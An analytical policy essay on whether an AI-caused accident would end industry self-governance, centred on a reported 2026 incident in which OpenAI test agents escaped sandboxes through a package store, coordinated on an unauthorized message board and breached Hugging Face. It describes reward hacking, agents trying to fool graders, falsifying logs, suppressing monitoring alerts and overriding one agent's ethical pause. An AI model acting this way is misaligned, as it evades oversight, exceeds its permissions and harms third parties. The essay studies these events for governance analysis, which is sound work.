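# Whether an accident caused by an AI model would end industry self-governance of frontier AI

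## What self-governance of frontier AI means and why an accident might end it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Self-governance means that developers write their own safety rules, apply them and judge whether they have followed them. Since 2025, California and the European Union have imposed some legal duties on developers, mainly to publish and report information. But in the summer of 2026, developers still mostly decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to train, use in-house or release.

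Many people who want stricter rules have assumed that an accident would end self-governance, as accidents have changed the rules for ships, medicines and aircraft. That assumption was tested in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human attacker directing them. An event like that might lead to licences, government approval before release or a regulator with real power over developers, but it might also lead to little more than a better test environment.

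### Frameworks, misuse and accidents

Self-governance is easiest to see when a company changes its own rules. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep a model's risks acceptably low. Anthropic then removed that language, which it could do without any government's permission.

A developer usually sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI's framework, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes as an effort at self-regulation, has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses it when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises in that case to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it also decides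 whether a model has crossed the threshold. After the July intrusion, Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model involved had crossed it, and the company did not respond.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause, such as when a criminal has a model write code for breaking into a bank. In a model-caused accident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, the harm or intrusion comes from the model's own behaviour, and no human intended or directed it. The usual explanation is misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend. The larger fear is loss of control, in which the developer can no longer direct, contain or stop the model.

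An accident might threaten self-governance in a way that misuse does not, because there is no culprit outside the company and the developer's own precautions are the obvious place to look for fault. After misuse, the developer can close the culprit's account and tighten access. Yet much of the work on frameworks went into preventing misuse. According to Anthropic (2026), the stricter safeguards it switched on in May 2025 are mainly meant to stop people of fairly modest means from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made "high-stakes sabotage" a separate category in its framework only in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The category covers the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how its successors are trained or deployed. The February revision also removed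 the framework's references to cyber operations.

### From the White House pledges to the first laws

The voluntary system took shape on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The document set no test result that would keep a model off the market and no penalty for breaking a promise. The administration presented it as a first step, to be followed by an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

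Two months later Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model showed a dangerous capability, such as being able to give real help with building a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the idea. It also hoped that when a model crossed one of the capability thresholds, the company could take its evidence to governments and argue for rules that bound everybody. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had one by early 2026.

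In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations turned the practice into a common pledge. They included the big American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's page for the commitments lists further organisations that had signed by February 2025. Voluntary promises went little further than this, and each company still set its own thresholds and did its own measuring, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

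Anthropic then retreated in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. It split its old commitments into things it would do regardless of competitors and things it only recommended to the whole industry, and it dropped the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic said that some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said the evidence of danger had been unclear. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, which ruled out calling them safe but didn't show that they were dangerous, and slower studies finished only after stronger models had arrived.

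Williams and Freund were fairly sympathetic on balance. They pointed out that the pledge had always contained an escape clause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. They also noted that Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published risk reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some observers were harsher and concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worth nothing. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

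Anthropic had expected test results to persuade governments that frontier AI needs outside control, but by its own account they did not. If laboratory measurements cannot persuade governments, an accident that everybody can see might.

By early July 2026, part of the voluntary system had become law. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report certain serious incidents to the state and, as Williams and Freund mention, file quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill before it passed. New York had enacted the RAISE Act, which also requires a published framework, but its duties were not due to begin until January 2027. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose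 models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice sets out how, including the safety reports they should write.

### Six levels of outside control

"Regulation" can mean anything from a required form to a ban, so the scale below orders levels of outside control from least to most.

1. **Company policy.** The developer sets rules for itself and can change them when it likes.
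2. **Public commitment.** The developer has made a promise to governments or the public. Breaking it costs reputation, but no law enforces it. The Seoul pledge belongs here.
3. **Compulsory disclosure.** The law obliges the developer to publish its framework or report incidents. What goes into the framework remains largely the developer's choice. SB 53 belongs here.
4. **Compulsory audit.** An outsider whom the developer cannot turn away checks whether it follows its framework, or whether the framework is any good. The auditor may be a public body or an independent verification organisation, a private firm that holds a government licence to do such work.
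5. **Power to order corrections or a halt.** An authority can make the developer fix a fault, withdraw a model or stop a training run.
6. **Licence or approval in advance.** The developer may not go ahead until a government agrees. Under licensing, a company needs a permit to train or release certain models, and the government can take the permit away. Under pre-deployment approval, each model needs its own decision before release.

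Who enforces the rules is a separate question. It could be a standalone regulator, meaning an agency whose main task is overseeing AI, an office inside an existing department, or the courts. The creation of a new agency is a poor measure of government control. An agency that can only collect reports leaves developers freer than a three-person office in a commerce department that can stop a training run.

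Self-governance ends when someone outside the company has the legal power to overrule its judgement that a model is safe enough. Licensing, pre-deployment approval and a standing power to order a halt all meet that test. Disclosure requirements do not, because the developer still writes the rules and makes the decision. A compulsory audit means the developer is no longer the only one judging its conduct, but if a bad result has no consequences, the audit weakens self-governance without ending it. An audit that the developer must pass before release does end it, because it is a form of pre-deployment approval.

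A lawsuit against one company would not end self-governance either. Damages may make that developer more careful, and others may take note, but each company still decides whether to release the models it builds.

### How an accident would have to work

The argument that an accident will bring outside control has five links:

1. People attribute the accident to the model's own behaviour, and not to a hacker, an ordinary software bug or a careless employee.
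2. Blame falls on the developer.
3. The developer's safety framework comes to look like the thing that failed.
4. Demand for outside rules rises among voters, victims and officials.
5. A legislature passes a law that gives an outsider power over developers.

Written out step by step, the argument is more fragile than it sounds in conversation. As an illustration, if each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in six. The chain is also a simplification, since laws sometimes pass before anyone has settled who was to blame. But it shows where the process from accident to law could break down, and political scientists have written a good deal about where it usually does.

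A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and may open the way to new policy. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the attention of the US government. Thomas Birkland later gave it a narrower meaning that researchers could test. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) restates his definition of a potential focusing event, which must be rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm could come, affect a particular community, and become known to the public and the political elite at the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until afterwards. He looked for effects over the two years after each event.

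Accidents sometimes lead to the changes reformers want. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and the clearest success is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, so the legislation was already under debate when the accident happened. Birkland attributed the end of the deadlock to public outrage at highly visible damage, which people could see in pictures of oiled birds.

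Birkland's work suggests that the early links, where people decide what happened and whose fault it was, would be a problem after an AI accident. Birkland had once assumed that a disaster makes causes clearer, but he withdrew much of that in the 2019 paper. A large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its aims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act long before an official commission reported on what had gone wrong, and the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Lax aviation security, which aviation experts had known about beforehand, got less public attention than one might expect. After school shootings in the United States, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress then acted mainly on what was within its reach, which was criminal penalties and money for school security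 and violence prevention. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry could argue that its safety systems had worked.

After an AI accident without casualties, a developer can similarly present the event as a security failure that any firm might suffer, or as a test that found a weakness in time. Members of the public may go further. Platformer collected reactions to the July intrusion in which people called it a marketing stunt, or said that a model without intentions is no reason to worry. If that view prevails, the process by which an accident could end self-governance stops at its first step.

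Birkland suggests that some vagueness about an event's causes leaves room for compromise, and that defenders of the status quo may resist change more strongly when one party is too clearly to blame.

In Kingdon's theory, reform can still fail after an accident has created demand for it. He describes problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams. Problems come and go, experts and officials work out proposals whether or not anybody is asking for them, and the political mood shifts with elections and lobbying. A policy window is the short period in which the three meet, and "policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a proposal, try to push it through. An accident supplies only the problem. If no workable proposal is ready, or the people in power are hostile to it, the window closes without reform. Both sides know that time is short. Birkland describes reformers hurrying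 to attach their remedy to the event while opponents try to slow things down until the alarm has faded and the costs of the remedy are clearer.

A problem can also reach the agenda without leading to a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes later work that splits Kingdon's window in two. In the first window, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the second, the proposal has to survive vetoes, the balance of power between parties, and bargaining, and many do not. Two of the findings that Signé reports concern AI. Daniel Schiff found in 2024 that public discussion of AI on social media drew the attention of US policymakers only when it was about economics, and that discussion of ethics had no such effect. Khanal and colleagues argued in 2025 that the big technology companies now operate in all three of Kingdon's streams,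 by helping to define the problem, offering themselves as the solution and lobbying over the result. Frontier developers also come close to supplying the government with most of its expertise on the matter in dispute, which oil companies did not do when they lobbied after the Exxon Valdez.

Together, these theories suggest that an accident could produce a law quite quickly without ending self-governance, because the law could still leave the decision about safety with the developer. When a policy window opens, proposals that already exist have an advantage. In mid-2026 the proposals that had become state law, in California and New York, were mainly about disclosure. California's legislature had passed a tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required audits and made developers keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

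### The argument over warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic AI had been arguing about this for years. They use the term "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to show a danger but not serious enough to be a catastrophe.

Optimists thought the right incident could be decisive. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor argued that catching a capable model clearly trying to get around security measures and escape would be an adequate warning shot, because it would show both impressive skill and obvious misalignment. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot*, online by February 2026, argued that governments are bad at acting on abstract future risks, but that after an accident they would be responding to a failure that had already happened. Pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight might then be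 open to discussion. The essay expressed less confidence that the response would be a good one, and gave this as a reason to prepare.

*Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The evidence would also have to be specific enough to write sensible rules from. An accident could provide such evidence, or it could show the danger without making clear what the rules should be.

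Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected governments to do very little after an AI accident. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. It had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and Soares had urged allies to use the moment to win restrictions on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. This should have been easy, since governments often fund the research themselves and few people have a stake in it, but the effort got almost nowhere. Soares saw little reason to expect governments to do better on AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and a more abstract argument against it. Anyone who expects them to, Soares wrote, has to explain why sensible advisers would be so much louder in 2041 than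 they were in 2021.

Readers disagreed, and one listed cases in which governments had acted firmly on a threat, sometimes before any harm occurred: the 2001 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and had found it surprisingly easy to gain influence. Several thought that one failure was weak evidence about institutions as large and uneven as governments.

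The COVID comparison has another limitation. The origin of the pandemic stayed in dispute, so nobody could establish that the laboratories a ban would have restricted were responsible. Of the five links, attribution was the one that failed, and we can learn little from that about what governments do when the cause is clear. Soares was also asking for global coordination on a whole line of research, which is a larger demand than a national law that lets an authority halt a training run. Neither point weakens his argument about commercial interests, which should worry reformers most.

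A comment under Soares's essay suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to take more care, or to slow down together, without any change in policy. Neither camp dwelt on this possibility. It might improve safety, but it could also make outside control less likely, because companies that visibly reform themselves weaken the case for forcing them to reform.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* an AI system that runs hospital equipment and decides that patients in intensive care would be better off dead. Thousands die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore concludes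 that accidents normally cause confusion, and that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

Her real example is more telling than the invented one. She writes that safety researchers had long agreed to treat deceptive behaviour by a model during training as a reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found something like this, the same people argued about whether it was quite what they had meant, and the chance to act passed.

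The writer Gwern Branwen raised a more basic objection in 2023, in remarks about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that are quoted in a comment under Elmore's essay. By definition, nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, so someone can always dismiss it as an "easily patched minor bug". Whether an event counts as a warning shot then depends on whom it convinces. This is a real problem for the optimists, because an accident mild enough to count as a warning is also mild enough to explain away.

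Still, Elmore and the optimists agreed that the result would depend on work done beforehand, as Kingdon's theory also predicts. Little of that work existed. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an advocate's essay online by June 2026, asked how people worried about AI should make their case once a crisis had opened a policy window, and found that very little had been written on the question, for AI or for anything else.

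## The accident: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. It thought somebody had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open model that had none. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that they had broken in during an internal test.

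The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model tries to write a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI uses it to measure a model's hacking ability before deciding what safeguards the model needs. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) that had no direct connection to the internet. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which was connected to the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

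### From a missing file to a break-in

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package store, and failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

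On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Their traffic grew so heavy that the service went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff discovered the takeover the next day, took the system offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents regained internet access through a different flaw, and by the end of the day they had a new message board.

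Over the next few days, one agent took control of a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the break-in. On 10 July another agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents used weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processes datasets, first to read secrets from its servers and then to run their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one process to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

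OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July about its own network, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

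### The damage

The break-in injured nobody, and the known damage was small. According to the Hugging Face report quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, stored in five datasets. The only customer records they read were operational metadata connected with search queries, according to a passage of the same report on the link blog skybrian-links. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services. Modal's platform was not breached.

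The agents' access went much further than the damage they did. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people misread the figure of five datasets, because it counts customer content, not how far the agents got. By 12 July the agents held keys to Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

OpenAI's controls deserve little credit for the gap between the two. Forlini notes that a Hugging Face engineer told readers the agents had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. One agent held a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, but decided against using it that way. The attack had already faded before Hugging Face shut it down, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Outside investigators could not establish why they stopped.

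The event is therefore an imperfect test of how accidents affect self-governance. It meets Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event mainly because it suggests that greater harm is possible. It produced no pictures like those of the oiled birds in Alaska, and the victim was a technology company whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI, in OpenAI's own announcement, for its collaboration. If governments did little afterwards, we could infer only a limited amount about how they would respond to an accident that killed people.

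### The causes OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, names four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the break-in. The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the old example of a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course. In an example from the new model's training, OpenAI asked an agent to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. It received a high reward, and rewarding a behaviour in training makes a model more likely to repeat it. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents came to probe their surroundings for this kind of flaw more often.

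The agents rarely gave up, which made things worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents, the more likely they were to find the board and join in. OpenAI now says it wants to train models to report a broken task or stop safely, which suggests that its earlier training did little to reward stopping.

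Communicating through the message board was itself unauthorised. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In training, an agent would leave a note for itself to use later, and another agent would find it and infer that other agents were present.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and continued, although no human had given permission.

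This is strong evidence for the first step from accident to law, that the model's own behaviour caused the accident. Ordinary software flaws played a part, but the agents went looking for them, and no outside hacker was involved. Much of the behaviour also came from traits OpenAI had deliberately trained for, such as persistence and teamwork.

OpenAI's technical report also calls the event an "outlier scenario", which it attributes to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. That description fits the scale of the event better than the agents' behaviour. By OpenAI's figures, agents increasingly cheated and shared data during training, and in May they had already accessed the internet without permission on tasks unrelated to hacking.

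### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company, took no payment and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

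Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI's first account mainly about motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. They found that within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers, so the agents had little need to steal any. But the agents had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to reach its answer. Most of them wanted to get information from Hugging Face about this grader so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 per cent mainly wanted this information and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the investigators did not have time to check that classification carefully.

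OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that checked how an agent got its answer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. OpenAI acknowledges this in its August summary, but the technical report published the same day still explains the break-in mostly as a search for answers. The explanation matters because stealing answers spoils one test, whereas a model that studies how to deceive its examiners gives developers a reason to doubt other tests too.

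The two accounts also differ on the agents' scruples. OpenAI quotes agents that left the board or objected to a tactic, and concludes that some ethical boundaries remained active. Wijk and colleagues found such cases too, including a veto on emailing a dataset's owner under false pretences from a hijacked system, but they regard them as rare. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of those active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

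The accounts of the agents' tampering with records are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. The falsifications they saw were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning about them was almost always about fooling the automated grader, not people. OpenAI's monitors may have read a different log from the one the investigators received, but neither account settles whether they did.

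The investigation had limits that OpenAI set or agreed to. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the training period and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it would mislead them about it. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. METR had called for outside investigators to examine that kind of root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The evidence below on safeguards and training therefore comes from OpenAI's examination of itself.

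### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

OpenAI ran the test without most of the protections that surround its public products. It deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because a test can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses to try. The agents also lacked the standard instructions that tell a public model to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. Accurate measurement did not require leaving them off, because a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm does not make a model worse at hacking.

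OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and says these protections could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence of what the July version would have caught.

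OpenAI received several warnings before the breach but let testing continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The people on call advised that the run could continue. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent use the board and agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or understand why it mattered. They repaired the flaws they knew of and let the tests restart. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

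Whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework depends on how dangerous the research model was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold. It requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If the research model was Critical, OpenAI was developing it without the protection it had promised, but if it was only High, the framework's main safeguards did not yet apply because OpenAI was not going to release it.

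In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, both said the model seemed to meet the definition of Critical, which requires success against many well-defended systems. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. Its technical report supports the critics' case, since it concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) raises the possibility of a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model, but treats the Hugging Face incident as a separate development.

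OpenAI can reasonably argue that it was running the test to find out how capable the model was, so it could not yet apply a rating. This defence is weaker for the days just before the break-in. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about a previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents had found and used to take over Artifactory. One flaw in one product does not meet the definition of Critical, but it was a good reason to reassess the model before letting it continue. OpenAI's account of those days describes repairs to Artifactory but no reassessment of the model.

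On the public evidence, it is more likely that OpenAI followed its framework and the framework was inadequate. The rules focused on what a model might do after release and required too little protection during the tests meant to reveal the danger. OpenAI came close to agreeing in August. It said that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI may still have violated the framework, but OpenAI itself decides whether it did.

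Whether OpenAI broke its own rules affects which reform would have helped. An outside auditor checking compliance might have caught a plain violation, but if OpenAI kept to its rules, the auditor could have given it a clean report on 7 July. Preventing this accident would have required someone with the authority to say that the rules themselves were too weak, or to stop the test after the first takeover of Artifactory.

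### Similar incidents

Anthropic also lost control of a test that summer. By 31 July it had disclosed what the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called its "own embarrassing cyber incident". Its model, Claude, had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline that accompanies Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The cheating that underlies such incidents is even more common. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in July that every model it had examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, Axios reported.

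OpenAI's review also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other tests. In May, six weeks before the break-in, agents on an unrelated research project had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay to the internet on the platform. All of these cases were much smaller than the July attack, but together they make it hard to blame the accident on one badly configured server at one company. They are a better argument for binding rules on every frontier developer than for singling out OpenAI.

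## Misuse, security breach or malfunction: how developers describe incidents

When an AI model causes harm, the developer usually holds the logs, so the fullest account tends to come from the company with the most to lose. It can call the event misuse, a security breach or a malfunction. Calling it a breach emphasises the software flaw that the model got through, while calling it a malfunction means that the model did something its developer never intended. These descriptions can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, but the emphasis affects whether people blame the developer and its safety framework.

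### What a developer gains from each description

When a developer describes an incident as misuse, it attributes the harm to a third party. Its safety framework remains credible because it already allowed for attempted misuse, and catching the culprit can even look like proof that the framework works. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, expected that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, people would have called it cyber-espionage, and an indictment or sanctions would have followed. Governments have no such established response to a break-in that nobody intended.

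Describing an incident as a malfunction also has legal advantages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, though the law on hacking by AI is still unclear. Admitting a malfunction also shows candour, which helps a company that wants governments to trust it. The admission can also advertise the model, since breaking into another technology company shows that it is capable.

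Critics also suspect that developers want to frighten governments into rules that burden their rivals. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had misused its model Claude, Yann LeCun of Meta said that people who wanted to capture regulation were scaring the public to get open models regulated out of existence. A developer can therefore attract this suspicion by reporting misuse, even without a malfunction. The suspicion is weaker when the rule is a duty to report incidents, because a short report burdens a small rival very little.

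Candid disclosures can be used against a developer, though. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, the complaint cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer's lawyers could reasonably read the California suit as a reason to publish less.

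Calling an incident a security breach is a compromise between calling it misuse and calling it a malfunction. The developer admits that something went wrong but places the incident in a familiar category, where the remedy is a patch and even careful firms are sometimes victims. The flaw may also be in another company's product, as it was in July.

### The same break-in under two laws

How an incident is described can also determine whether the developer has to report it to the government. For example, an AI agent might break into a company's servers and copy private files, injuring nobody but causing a few million dollars' worth of damage. This would be misuse if a customer had tricked the developer's public model into doing it, or a malfunction if the model had done it unprompted while the developer was testing it.

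*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), a state law, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and it also lists four kinds. The bill's text dates from 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Kind of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill |
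|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with model weights | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Always |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if "causing death or bodily injury" | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The same condition |
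| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" |

In the misuse version, the developer doesn't have to report anything under either text. Nobody gained unauthorized access to the weights, and the damage is far below a billion dollars. The model followed its user's instructions, so the developer would say it never lost control of the model. The customer may have deceived the developer, but the deception clauses cover only "deceptive techniques" used by the model. The federal bill adds help with a "cyber weapon" to its list of catastrophic risks, but the thresholds for deaths and damage still apply.

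In the malfunction version, SB 53 still requires no report for loss of control because nobody was hurt, so only its clause on deception could apply. The FRONTIER Act bill, by contrast, lists "Loss of control of such model" with no further condition, so the developer would probably have to report within 72 hours. However, the bill does not define the phrase, and a developer that could have switched the model off at any moment might argue that it never lost control.

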